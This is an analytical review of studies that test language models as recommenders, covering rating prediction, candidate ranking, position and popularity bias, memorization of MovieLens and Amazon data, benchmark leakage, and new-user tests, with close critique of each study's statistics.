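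That explains why the models did worse than the item's average rating, but not why, on books, they also did worse than the user's average. A model can estimate the user's average from the ratings in the prompt, although the baseline may have used more than ten ratings.

Part of the gap on MovieLens may come from rounding. If the models answered in whole stars, they were at a disadvantage against averages such as 3.6. Rounding to the nearest star typically adds about 1/12 to the mean squared error, which would raise the film average's RMSE from 0.975 to about 1.02, within the range of the language models' scores.

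Adding three solved examples to the prompt increased the error for all three models on both datasets. GPT-3.5's error on MovieLens rose from 1.008 to 1.086. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the task, worked much better. The fine-tuned Flan-T5's error on MovieLens came within 0.013 of the trained transformer's, and the model needed only a small fraction of the training data to do well. But it needed other users' ratings, so this result does not show what a model can do without them.

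Matrix factorization scored 1.796 on books, which is worse than guessing the same number for everyone, so beating it here is weak evidence that a language model predicts ratings well. The training data had fewer than ten ratings per user, spread over nearly half a million books.

This test also measures personal taste less directly than it appears to. Kang and colleagues calculated how often each method predicts a higher rating for an item rated 4 or 5 than for one rated lower. Random guessing would score 0.5. On MovieLens, GPT-3.5 scored 0.679, while using each user's average rating as the prediction scored 0.727. That average is the same for every film, so it can't show which of two films a person would prefer. It scores well because the measure compares ratings from different people, some of whom rate more generously than others. A method can therefore score well by identifying generous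 raters and widely liked films.

### Adding the user's reviews

A star rating doesn't include the reason someone liked a film. Ryu and Yanaka tested whether users' reviews would help, using eight models that included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each prompt showed five films, books or recipes that a user had rated, with or without the user's reviews of them.

Adding reviews to the prompt raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, and lowered RMSE in 21. For o3 on films, the correlation rose by 0.147 and RMSE fell by 13%. The correlation again compares ratings from different people, but both versions of the prompt included the five scores, so the improvement must come from the text of the reviews.

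Ryu and Yanaka then paired each user's scores with other people's reviews. For films, this made predictions worse than giving no reviews, so the models were using the reviews' content. This does not quite show that they were inferring taste, because a scathing review next to a score of 9 would confuse any reader. A better sign of inferring taste is that reviews also helped when the five films were unlike the one to be predicted. For o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 12B, dissimilar films with reviews were more useful than similar films without them.

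When given reviews, o3 predicted film ratings with a lower RMSE than matrix factorization or simply predicting the user's average. But matrix factorization could learn from only five ratings per user in the test set, about 3,500 in total, compared with 882,000 in Kang's MovieLens training data. On books and recipes, predicting the user's average beat the language models. Most ratings in those datasets are at or near the maximum, so predicting a high score for everything works well.

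Asking the model to write a review as the user might, before giving a score, improved the correlation in 15 of 24 combinations. It helped smaller models most. Some of them had mostly answered 6 or 7 out of 10, and now used the ends of the scale more. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt made the results worse in five of the six cases tested, perhaps because the models listed reasons for and against and then settled on a middling score.

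### Picking the hidden item from a list

Ranking avoids the problem that some people rate more generously than others, because the model compares items for one person. Hou and colleagues hid the last film or video game in each user's history and mixed it with 19 random ones. They described the history to GPT-3.5 in three ways. The first prompt listed the items in order, the second also pointed out the most recent item, and the third used the history to make a worked example.

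| NDCG@10 | MovieLens-1M | Amazon games |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (calculated) | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| BM25, matching titles | 0.179 | 0.346 |
| UniSRec, trained on other datasets | 0.267 | 0.407 |
| GPT-3.5, plain history | 0.429 | 0.506 |
| GPT-3.5, latest item stressed | 0.442 | 0.535 |
| GPT-3.5, example from own history | 0.458 | 0.531 |
| Popularity baseline | 0.523 | 0.530 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.643 | 0.663 |
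| SASRec | 0.789 | 0.759 |

SASRec, a transformer trained on the order in which users choose items, did far better than every other method on both datasets. GPT-3.5 did much better than the other methods that weren't trained on these users, but it did worse than the popularity baseline on films and about as well on games. Popularity is a strong baseline here because most of the 19 random items are obscure.

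GPT-4 scored 0.629 on games, compared with 0.503 for GPT-3.5 on the same sample, and came close to matrix factorization. On films it scored 0.467, slightly below GPT-3.5's 0.488. Hou and colleagues ran this comparison once, on 200 users, so the difference on films could easily be chance, though the one on games is probably real. Two small open models, Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-13B, did about as well as random order.

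A plausible explanation for the difference between films and games is the amount of data per user. MovieLens-1M users had rated about 165 films each on average, whereas the Amazon users had reviewed about eight games each. Collaborative filtering therefore has much more data to learn from on MovieLens, while a language model's content knowledge doesn't depend on how many ratings a site has collected.

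### What the model takes from the history

A model that puts famous films first would beat random order without using any information about the user. To check for this, Hou and colleagues replaced each user's history with randomly chosen items. Rankings got worse, so GPT-3.5 was using the real histories.

Shuffling a real history made almost no difference, even though the prompt said that the user had watched the films in that order. GPT-3.5 was treating the history as an unordered set of liked items and not accounting for recent changes in the user's interests. The two prompts emphasizing the latest item were meant to fix this, and they helped a little. Order may also mean less in MovieLens than the prompt implied, because the site records when people rate films, not when they watch them, and people often rate many films in one sitting. SASRec may have learned patterns in how people enter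 ratings that are unrelated to what they want to watch.

Rankings got worse as the history in the prompt grew from the user's latest 5 items to the latest 50. Hou and colleagues suggest that the model gives every item equal weight, so the many older choices outweigh the few recent ones. This weakens the case for replacing collaborative filtering with a language model, because collaborative filtering generally improves as a user's record grows.

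The researchers also varied the wrong candidates to see which kinds misled the model. On MovieLens, GPT-3.5 did badly when the other candidates were popular films, which suggests that it relied heavily on popularity. On games, popular candidates and candidates with similar text were about equally hard. Games that collaborative methods had retrieved also lowered its scores, though less than they lowered SASRec's.

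### The order of the candidates

The drop for films near the end of the list showed that GPT-3.5's rankings depended on the order in which the candidates were listed, which should not matter. Ranking three shuffled lists and merging the results only partly fixed this.

In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) tested ways to reduce the effect of candidate order on a model's rankings. They gave three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters the same 25 candidates in 20 different orders. On film ratings from MovieLens-32M, changing the order reversed the model's preference for about 18% to 21% of pairs of films. Merging three shuffled rankings reduced this to 13% or 14%. Having the model pick one film at a time, with the remaining films reshuffled after each pick, reduced it to between 9% and 12% but required 25 runs of the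 model for each list.

A third remedy estimated each model's position bias and corrected for it. It put a right answer in the top five more often than any other method, for all three models and on both films and books. But its rankings were by far the least consistent, so a user might not get the same recommendations twice, despite the better average score.

The direction of the bias also varies between models, so a correction that works for one could make another worse. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, favoured candidates near the end of the list, whereas GPT-3.5 had neglected them.

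Newer commercial systems are also sensitive to the order of the options. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* tested OpenAI's Decisions, a service that runs GPT-6 Luna and returns a probability for each option. Changing the order of 20 Amazon films or TV shows moved the right one into or out of the top ten in 35% of comparisons between two orders. Two random rankings would differ in this way 50% of the time. The rate was 27% for Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe that is specialized for such choices. Average scores did not change significantly, so a study that reports only averages would not reveal this sensitivity.

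### Popularity and variety

GPT-3.5 tended to put popular items near the top of its rankings. Hou and colleagues found that shorter histories reduced this tendency, perhaps because each item then had more influence. The tendency is a disadvantage for language models only if other recommenders have less of it.

Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, made that comparison with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They listed what a user liked and asked for 50 recommendations, without providing candidates to choose from. With a plain request, about 71% of the lists were too short or repeated items. Telling the model to act as a recommender system eliminated the repeats. The researchers then matched the titles to each dataset's catalogue and scored the first ten.

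| | GPT-4 | RP3β | Popularity baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@10, books | 0.093 | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| NDCG@10, music | 0.283 | 0.315 | 0.101 |
| NDCG@10, films | 0.182 | 0.283 | 0.149 |
| Average popularity, books | 40 | 44 | 138 |
| Average popularity, music | 102 | 153 | 348 |
| Average popularity, films | 96 | 100 | 182 |
| Share of catalogue used, books | 45% | 85% | 1% |
| Share of catalogue used, music | 63% | 55% | 2% |
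| Share of catalogue used, films | 30% | 40% | 2% |

RP3β was the most accurate collaborative method on all three datasets. "Average popularity" is the average number of training records per recommended item, and "share of catalogue used" is the share of items the method recommended to at least one user.

GPT-4 recommended slightly less popular books and films than RP3β did, and much less popular music. For music and films, every collaborative method that was more accurate than GPT-4 also recommended more popular items on average. So GPT-4 favours popular items, but no more than its best competitors do. Its lists were less varied than RP3β's for books and films, but more varied for music.

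Di Palma and colleagues also report that GPT-4's recommendations were highly novel, especially for books. But their novelty scores count only unfamiliar items that the user turned out to like. Random recommendations get the lowest novelty scores on all three datasets, even though they are mostly obscure. GPT-4's high novelty score on books therefore largely reflects its high accuracy.

That accuracy is nearly twice the score of the best conventional method. The books dataset has only about nine records per user, so it is another case where language models do well with little collaborative signal. The datasets are also old and public, so the models may have seen parts of them in training.

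### Whether newer models change the order

In 2023, trained recommenders clearly outperformed language models. The strongest evidence that this has changed comes from *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking*, which tested GPT-6 Sol on three kinds of Amazon products. The researchers kept only users whose hidden item was in the top 200 of SASRec, a trained recommender, then mixed that item with the other items SASRec ranked highest. GPT-6 Sol had the highest NDCG@10 in all 12 combinations of product type and list length.

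| NDCG@10 | Random order (calculated) | SASRec | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films and TV, 20 candidates | 0.227 | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.307 |
| Games, 20 candidates | 0.227 | 0.081 | 0.327 | 0.380 |
| Books, 20 candidates | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.397 | 0.444 |
| Films and TV, 200 candidates | 0.023 | 0.096 | 0.043 | 0.099 |
| Games, 200 candidates | 0.023 | 0.081 | 0.047 | 0.122 |
| Books, 200 candidates | 0.023 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.183 |

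The results for 20 candidates are unfair to SASRec. Like matrix factorization on Hou's retrieved films, it has to find the right item among items it already ranked highly, so it scores far below random order. DCNv2, another recommender trained on the same data, also scores below random order with 20 candidates.

With 200 candidates, the list is essentially SASRec's own top 200, and the handicap disappears. GPT-6 Sol then matches SASRec on films and TV, scores about 50% higher on games, and scores more than twice as high on books. It used the ten latest items in each history, with its extra reasoning turned off. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna falls below SASRec on all three when it writes out a ranking. Through Decisions, which runs the same model but returns probabilities, it beats SASRec on games (0.093) and books (0.121) but falls below it on films and TV. Jev also beats SASRec on games (0.107)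 and books (0.152) and falls below it on films and TV. GPT-6 Sol took 6 to 9 seconds per user to rank 200 items.

SASRec may also have been a weak baseline. On Wang's smaller sample of Amazon films, it did 47% worse than a simple form of matrix factorization. The GPT-6 result would be more convincing if the comparison included stronger collaborative methods.

Wang reached a much less favourable conclusion by testing all users, including those whose hidden item was never retrieved. None of the language models, which included two versions of DeepSeek-V4, significantly beat collaborative filtering on any dataset. On Amazon films, three of four DeepSeek-V4 configurations did significantly worse, and the larger version scored 43% below collaborative filtering when allowed to reason at length.

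I would not read much into these differences. Wang notes that only five or six of the study's 500 users had a hidden film among the 30 candidates in the prompts. For everyone else, reordering those candidates could not change the score. Even if one method did better for all six users, the p-value would be about 0.03, yet the lowest reported value is 0.0007. Either those runs showed the models more candidates or something is wrong with the test.

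*RouteRec* (2026) also reports a poor result for Grok 4.1 Fast. Given 20 candidates from SASRec, Grok ranked the hidden item in its top ten in 17.6% of 500 cases, compared with 16.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 25.4% for BM25. But the 20 candidates included the hidden item only 36.4% of the time, so the result does not show how much of the gap was due to Grok.

On MovieLens, language models have not yet outperformed conventional recommenders in the tests here, but those tests used weaker models than GPT-6 Sol. Dong and colleagues made sure the right film was always in the candidate list, and their 8-billion-parameter model ranked it in the top ten for 21.9% of users. The figure was 41.9% for the popularity baseline and 49.0% for LightGCN, a collaborative method that learns from the network of users and items. On art supplies and games from Amazon, the same language model matched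 or slightly beat the popularity baseline. In Wang's test on MovieLens-25M, all five language models scored below collaborative filtering, though the best was 6% lower and the difference was not significant.

### What a hidden choice leaves out

In all these rankings, only the hidden item counts as correct, although it is just one thing the person chose. The person might have liked several of the other candidates more. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this for their retrieved candidates and say a more faithful test might need a human study.

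The size of the problem is hard to measure. Li and colleagues had two models judge whether the titles recommended for the Reddit requests described earlier fitted what the person had asked for. GPT-5.6 accepted 67% of the titles and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 58%, probably far more than the share that people replying to the requests had suggested. Using models to judge models' recommendations gives weak evidence, but the results suggest that many answers counted as wrong are reasonable.

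The item counted as the correct answer may also not reflect the user's tastes. Hou and colleagues counted every rating as a choice, so the film that a model was supposed to rank first could be one that the user gave a single star. Purchases can also mislead, because some are presents for other people.

Recorded choices also depend on what people were shown. An earlier field experiment on MovieLens found that recommendations change which films people watch. If a site used collaborative filtering, its records will contain more of the items it recommends, which may give similar methods an advantage in the test. People also rate mainly what they chose to watch, and they mostly choose what they expect to like, so the records contain little evidence of how they would react to everything else.

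People know things about their own taste that these records leave out. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used 551 cases in which MovieLens members predicted how they would rate a film they had not seen, then rated it at least a day later. The members' predictions correlated at 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for collaborative methods trained on up to 33 million ratings and 0.34 for the site's own predictions. However, members were not clearly better than the trained methods at ranking their own films, and the sample covers only films that they went on to rate.

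Chen and colleagues' result is relevant to language models, although they did not test one, because a model that sees only a list of past ratings lacks the same information that collaborative methods lack. For example, someone may know that a film's trailer didn't interest them, or that a friend with similar taste loved the film. They could put that in a prompt, but tests on recorded ratings don't let them add it.

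## Whether the models have already seen the test data

Anyone can download MovieLens ratings and Amazon reviews, and language models are trained on text gathered from across the web, so a model's training data may include the ratings that a study withholds for testing. If the model has memorized that a user gave *Heat* a 5, it can predict that rating without inferring anything about the user's taste. A collaborative filtering method trained only on the remaining ratings can't do this, so comparing the two would unfairly favor the language model.

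### Three kinds of memory

If a user has watched the first two *Star Wars* films and a model correctly predicts *Return of the Jedi*, the model may simply know that this is the third film in the series. A recommender that works from text is supposed to have this kind of content knowledge.

The model's training data may instead have included a copy of the dataset, in which this user later rates *Return of the Jedi*. Memorizing a user's records invalidates the test, because it doesn't help the model recommend films to anyone outside the dataset.

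The model may instead have picked up collaborative signal from lists and forum posts, where people who mention the first two films tend to mention the third. This signal works equally well for new users, so there is little reason to call using it cheating.

In *Language Representations Can be What Recommenders Need*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for this last kind of memory. They gave language models only the titles of Amazon products and took the vector each model computed for a title. They represented each user by the average vector of the items that user had chosen, then trained a single matrix to transform all the vectors so that users were close to items they would choose. With vectors from Llama 2 7B, recall on films was 0.103, compared with 0.085 for the collaborative method LightGCN. On books it was slightly lower (0.066 against 0.072). With BERT's vectors, recall on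 films was only 0.042, which fits Penha and Hauff's finding that BERT knew little about what people consume together.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that language models may already contain collaborative signal. Their evidence is only suggestive, because they trained the matrix on users' choices. They point out that films about gay characters cluster together after the matrix transformation, although their titles have little in common. But a model could group these films using information about their subject matter, without any information about who watches them.

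All three kinds of memory come from a model's original training. Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied what models memorize during later fine-tuning on purchase sequences in *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation*. The fine-tuned models often recommended items that directly followed one of the user's items in other people's sequences, and did so more than a conventional model trained on the same data. This is ordinary learning from other users, and it is legitimate as long as the test records are kept out of the training data.

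### Completing a row of the dataset

Researchers test whether a model has memorized a dataset by giving it part of a row and asking for the rest. *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?* (Di Palma, Merra and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to MovieLens-1M, which consists of three text files. One lists each film's number, title and genres. Another lists each user's number, gender, age, occupation and postcode. The third contains the ratings and identifies users and films only by number.

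The prompt told the model to act as the dataset and showed it a few numbers with their correct entries. It then gave a new number, and the model's answer counted only if it matched the entry exactly. For the ratings file, the model got a user's number and one film the user had rated, and had to supply the next film. The table shows six of the nine models, and its last column is the average of the other three columns.

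| Exact matches (%) | Film titles | User details | Users' films | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.76 | 16.52 | 9.37 | 35.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.47 | 17.38 | 8.92 | 28.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.47 | 13.34 | 7.17 | 9.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.09 | 15.30 | 8.32 | 12.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 13.59 | 3.82 | 7.04 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.93 | 10.98 | 6.49 | 6.47 |

Later papers often quote two of these figures. The comparison of ChatGPT with conventional recommenders described earlier, also by Di Palma and colleagues, gives memorization rates of 80.76% for GPT-4 and 12.9% for Llama 3.1 405B. These rates aren't comparable, because the first is GPT-4o's, not GPT-4's, and covers only film titles, while the second is an average over all three files. For titles, the rates are 81% for GPT-4o and 15% for Llama. Averaged over all three files, they are 36% and 13%.

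*GLoSS* (2025), which introduced a recommender built on small Llama models, quotes the 12.9% along with 5.82% for Llama 3.1 8B, and argues that the risk of memorization in its own tests is low. The 5.82% appears in the original paper, but its table gives an average of 7.04%. *GLoSS* was also tested on Amazon data, and rates for MovieLens are weak evidence of how much Amazon data the models memorized.

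Neither of the quoted figures measures the share of ratings that a model can recall. GPT-4o's recall of film titles shows that its training data included the film list, since the films' ID numbers mean nothing outside MovieLens. But that list has only 3,883 entries, and a model could have read it without reading the million ratings. Knowing that film number 1 is *Toy Story* doesn't help to predict who likes it.

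The figures for users' films come closer to the kind of memory that would spoil a test, but they leave out the star ratings. They are also hard to interpret, because the paper gives no score for guessing and is unclear about what counts as correct. Its definition requires the next film in the user's record, but its description of the scoring mentions only a matching user and film. If any film in the record counted, guessing famous films could produce a rate of 9%, since a film picked at random appears in a user's record 4% to 5% of the time and a popular film much more often. If only the next film counted, 9% would be strong evidence of memorization.

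The user details are puzzling too. Llama 3.2 1B apparently reproduced 11% of users' details, postcodes included, but only 2% of film titles.

### Memory and recommendation scores

Di Palma, Merra and colleagues also had the nine models recommend films from users' histories. GPT-4o had an NDCG@10 of 0.195, compared with 0.036 for the best conventional method. They report that within each model family, models that had memorized more also recommended better, and they warn that memorization may be driving the scores.

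The pattern has exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B recovered less of every file than Llama 3.1 405B but recommended better (0.136 against 0.104). GPT-4o mini recovered slightly more film titles and users' films than Llama 3.1 70B but scored less than half as high. Across all nine models, NDCG@10 follows the harmless kind of memory, of film titles (rank correlation 0.70), more closely than the harmful kind, of users' films (0.33, which could easily be chance with so few models). Larger models also tend to know more about films and follow instructions better, which could explain why they both remember more titles and recommend better.

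The conventional recommenders' scores are suspiciously low. Even Llama 3.2 3B beat LightGCN here, whereas LightGCN easily beat a larger language model in Dong and colleagues' MovieLens test. The prompt also named MovieLens-1M and gave the user's number, which made memorized data easier to retrieve than in most recommendation studies.

### Other ways of detecting memorized data

In *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on the two smallest Llama models from the 2025 study. Prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions mostly produced invented titles and random numbers.

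The second method examines the model's internal activations instead of its answers. Colacicco and colleagues gave the 1-billion-parameter model true and false statements, such as that *Toy Story* is in MovieLens-1M (true) or that the made-up *Storymanji* is (false), and looked for a pattern in the activations that separated them. The pattern correctly classified 92% to 94% of the statements about film titles, but only 51% to 53% of those about users and ratings, where guessing would get 50%. They acknowledge that the pattern may only separate real titles from invented ones. False statements about real films missing from MovieLens would have made a better comparison.

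In the third method, a language model wrote 100 candidate prompts. The researchers tested them on part of the dataset and used the best ones as the starting point for new prompts. The results differ sharply from those of 2025.

| Exact matches (%) | Film titles | User details | Ratings file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, handwritten prompt (2025) | 1.93 | 10.98 | 6.49 |
| Llama 1B, best automatic prompt | 18.1 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
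| Llama 3.2 3B, handwritten prompt (2025) | 2.68 | 13.26 | 6.22 |
| Llama 3B, best automatic prompt | 26 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |

The automatically found prompts recovered about ten times as many titles as the handwritten ones, so the 2025 rates for titles were too low, at least for these models. But they recovered fewer users and ratings. Colacicco and colleagues suspect that models struggle to recall long numbers because they split them into pieces. That can't explain why handwritten prompts got 6% to 13% from the same models. Either the automatic search missed prompts that work, or the earlier figures counted something other than recall. The second seems more likely because the earlier user figures look odd.

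A test closer to actual recommendation also found very little memorization. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed models all but the last item in a user's record and asked for the missing one. On MovieLens-1M, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right 0.03% of the time, Mistral 0.18% and GPT-OSS 120B 0.22%. Picking one of the roughly 3,700 films at random would be right about 0.03% of the time. On Amazon books and beauty products, they found no measurable memorization. Larger models such as GPT-4o and newer ones such as GPT-6 may have memorized more.

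Testing on private data avoids most of the problem. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used shopping logs from an online platform, which the models are very unlikely to have seen. Given a search query, the models had to choose between the product a user bought and one the user had only looked at. With the query alone, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 68% to 71% of the time. Adding another user's history didn't help, but adding the user's own raised accuracy to between 79% and 83%. So the models can use a person's history without having memorized it.

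Hou and colleagues ran a similar test with random histories, but it is weaker evidence because it used public data. A model that had memorized those users' records would also do worse when their real histories were replaced, because it would need those histories to identify the users.

### Leaking the data on purpose

These probes don't measure how much a leak would change recommendation scores. To find out, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, trained a model on test data. They took a random 10% of MovieLens-1M or of a set of Amazon books, including a tenth of the test records. They mixed this with equally large samples from six other datasets, covering music, news, places visited and several kinds of products, and fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an open language model, on the mixture. They then built each of seven recommenders on both the original and the contaminated model.

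The score is AUC, which measures how often a liked item gets a higher prediction than a disliked one (random guessing scores 0.5). With the mixture, AUC rose in six of the 14 combinations of method and dataset, by up to 7.0%, and fell in the other eight, by up to 12.5%. The researchers then tested the two parts of the mixture separately for three methods on MovieLens. One of them, TALLRec, trains the language model on ratings written out as text, and the other two also give it collaborative signal.

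| AUC on MovieLens-1M | No leak | MovieLens only | Mixture | Other datasets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALLRec | 0.704 | 0.880 | 0.622 | 0.523 |
| CoLLM-MF | 0.723 | 0.823 | 0.769 | 0.635 |
| BinLLM | 0.738 | 0.846 | 0.782 | 0.623 |

Leaked data from the same dataset raised accuracy a great deal, and data from other domains lowered it by about as much. The drop may have more to do with the data's format than its subject. Product ratings from the site Epinions, written out as user histories like the MovieLens data, made little difference, while music tags and lists of product attributes lowered accuracy considerably.

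For BinLLM, Zhang and colleagues also split the test pairs by whether they were in the leaked data. AUC rose by 29.3% on the leaked pairs, to 0.959, but by only 2.6% on the others, to 0.756, so the model had mostly memorized answers rather than learned more about taste.

The direction of these effects is believable, but their size is doubtful. If a tenth of the test pairs had leaked, BinLLM's overall AUC could be at most about 0.80 given its scores on the two groups, but the table lists 0.846. BinLLM's scores for this mixture also match, to four decimals, its scores for a different mixture with two and a half times as much MovieLens data.

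Zhang and colleagues argue that real leaks would distort scores even more, because they fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, and training the whole model could fit the leaked data at least as well. That would follow if the whole model were trained only on the leaked data, but in ordinary training a dataset like MovieLens is a tiny part of the text, and the model may retain little of it.

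The experiment also provides little evidence about zero-shot recommendation. After the language model was trained on the mixture, the one method that used it without further training fell to almost exactly 0.5 on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues don't report how that method did when only the target dataset leaked, the case that matters for the tests in the previous section.

### Which results are in doubt

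The risk of leakage is highest when a recent model beats trained recommenders on old public data, as GPT-4 did on books and GPT-6 Sol did on Amazon products. No study covered here has tested GPT-6 for memorized records. The Reddit requests are also public, but GPT-3.5 did not do significantly worse on threads posted after its training data ended.

MovieLens ratings may be harder for a model to recall than the dataset's fame suggests. Most studies describe users by the titles of films they watched, but the ratings file identifies users and films only by number. To recall a record, the model would have to turn the titles into numbers, work out which user they belong to, and turn that user's next film number back into a title. Amazon reviews are easier to recall in principle, because they also appear on web pages next to the product's name.

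Sanner and colleagues' results are much safer from leakage because they collected new ratings from their own participants. PaLM's training data surely included text about the films, but it could not have included those ratings. Simulated users, such as those with invented flight preferences, have no earlier records that could have been in the training data.

Leakage also makes a language model's poor results more informative than its good ones. Having memorized the right answers should only help, so a model that does worse than collaborative filtering on public data would probably do no better on similar private data. GPT-3.5 could match 60% of MovieLens film numbers to their titles, yet it ranked films there less accurately than the popularity baseline. That result could be due to a poor choice of prompt, but not to leakage.

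## Tests with new users and new items

Several results so far fit the common claim that language models help most where records are scarce. GPT-4 did best on a books dataset with about nine records per user, and GPT-6 Sol's largest lead was also on books. But those datasets differ from MovieLens in many other ways, and the models may have memorized parts of them. A better test changes only how much the recommender knows about a user or an item.

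New users and new items need separate tests because a new item has no ratings, while the items a new user might like usually have many ratings from other people.

### Cutting histories short

In *CascadeRec*, a conference paper released in November 2026, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2027) simulated new users by keeping only the latest 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 items from existing users' histories, with 200 users for each length. A collaborative method ranked the candidate items, and two open language models, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3.5-27B, then reordered them without training on the task.

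For Amazon electronics, the candidates were the right product and 19 sampled others. For MovieLens, they were the ten films that the collaborative method ranked highest in the whole catalogue. Those ten usually left out the right film, so the MovieLens scores are much lower. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the collaborative method's ranking.

| NDCG@10 | 1 item | 3 items | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
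|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics, collaborative order | 0.507 | 0.534 | 0.542 | 0.562 | 0.545 |
| Electronics, Mistral | 0.356* | 0.471* | 0.479* | 0.495* | 0.513 |
| Electronics, Qwen | 0.410* | 0.511 | 0.525 | 0.504* | 0.551 |
| Films, collaborative order | 0.059 | 0.076 | 0.074 | 0.071 | 0.038 |
| Films, Mistral | 0.053 | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.048* |
| Films, Qwen | 0.061 | 0.070 | 0.073 | 0.069 | 0.041 |

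With one known electronics purchase, Mistral's reranking scored 30% lower than the original candidate order, and Qwen's scored 19% lower. Both still did much better than random order, which would score 0.227, so a single product title provided some useful information.

The figures show the harm shrinking less steadily as histories grow than Zhao and colleagues report. Qwen's loss on electronics is not significant with three or five items but is significant again with ten. Each column also covers different users, so some of the variation across a row is unrelated to history length.

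The only significant gain came from Mistral on films with 20 items, and it is weak evidence. The right film was among the ten candidates for only 8.5% of those users, or 17 people. Mistral's score was lower than with three, five or ten items, and it exceeded the collaborative score only because that score fell further. The table also has ten film comparisons. If they were independent and the models made no real difference, at least one would look significant about 40% of the time.

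Zhao and colleagues also tried using more computation for users with five items or fewer, either by asking the same question three times and merging the rankings or by using three prompts with different personas. For users with one electronics purchase, Mistral's score fell from 0.356 to 0.337 and 0.340, respectively, while Qwen's hardly changed, at 0.419 and 0.408. The models seem to have lacked information about the person that further reasoning could not supply.

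Qwen at first answered 97% of the film requests with essays about its recommendations instead of a list. The software could not read the essays and fell back on the collaborative order, so Qwen's scores looked almost identical to the baseline's and could easily have been mistaken for a good result. Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem only because they were logging unreadable answers. A stricter prompt reduced the failures on films to about 10%, but those that remained may still make Qwen look slightly closer to the baseline than it was.

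### Why one purchase can be enough

The collaborative baseline does surprisingly well with a single item because only the user is new. It has already learned the item vectors from other users' records, and it computes the new user's vector from whatever items it has for that user, a step called folding in.

In the matrix factorization formula from the first section, suppose the item vectors are fixed and a new user has given one rating r, to an item with vector q. The user vector that minimizes (r − q·p)² + λ‖p‖² is then p = r·q / (‖q‖² + λ). It points in the same direction as q, so the user's predicted ratings are high for items with similar vectors, which the same people tend to like.

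Suppose someone has given *Paddington* a 5 and rated nothing else. *Paddington*'s vector in the earlier example was (2.2, 0.8), so with λ = 0.5 the user's vector is about (1.84, 0.67). If *Alien* has the vector (2.1, 0.9) and *Heat* has (0.3, 1.5), the predicted ratings are 4.5 and 1.6. These predictions combine the user's one rating with what the method learned from Ana, Ben and Carla. Zhao and colleagues applied the same principle in a version designed for purchases, which also treats a user not choosing an item as weak evidence that they don't want it.

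A language model that sees only the title *Paddington* has no access to those vectors. It may know that the film is a gentle comedy about a bear, but this would not lead it to recommend *Alien*.

Some features of the test helped the baseline. Zhao and colleagues kept only electronics with at least 20 reviews, so every product had a well-trained vector. The wrong answers were sampled, and earlier tests showed that collaborative methods can often rule out such answers easily. The simulated new users were also in the data that produced the item vectors, unlike someone who had just joined. On MovieLens, the 1,000 test users were about a sixth of all users. These advantages may explain part of the gap, but a real shop also has many well-known products, and its new customers benefit from other people's purchases.

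### Results that favour language models

Di Palma and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. When they compared ChatGPT with conventional recommenders, they looked separately at users with at most ten records. For these users, RP3β was again the best collaborative method.

| NDCG@10, at most ten records | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | RP3β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.035 |
| Music | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.239 |
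| Films | 0.112 | 0.141 | 0.079 |

For films and music, this reverses the result for all users, where RP3β was more accurate than either model, as the claim about scarce records predicts. However, the reported shares of correct recommendations imply that there were only 13 film users and 38 music users. GPT-4 made five correct film recommendations to RP3β's three, and 36 correct artist recommendations to RP3β's 34. Only the books comparison has enough users to support a conclusion, and GPT-4 was already ahead there over all users. Memorized data could also have helped the models here, as in the full comparison.

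In *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?* (2025), Tan, Zheng and colleagues had small language models predict star ratings for Amazon products. Each zero-shot prompt contained some of the user's reviews and some of other people's reviews of the product. For users with five ratings or fewer, a 3-billion-parameter Llama without fine-tuning generally had a smaller average error than recommenders trained on the data, but the trained recommenders were generally better for users with more ratings.

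This result depends on the error measure. Say a product gets seven ratings of 5 and three of 3. Always predicting 5 gives an average error of 0.6 stars, while predicting the mean of 4.4 gives 0.84. Squaring the errors makes large ones count for more, and always predicting 5 then scores 1.2, while the mean still scores 0.84. Many Amazon ratings are 5s, so a method that predicts 5 nearly every time does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

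Tan and colleagues report only average error for users with few ratings. Across all users, the best trained recommender had a lower squared error than every zero-shot model on all eight datasets. The results for their fine-tuned model depended heavily on which measure it was trained to reduce. On musical instruments, its average error was 0.53 and its squared error 0.92 when they trained it to reduce average error, and 0.66 and 0.74 when they trained it to reduce squared error. The advantage for new users may therefore come mostly from predicting high ratings, which requires no knowledge of anyone's taste.

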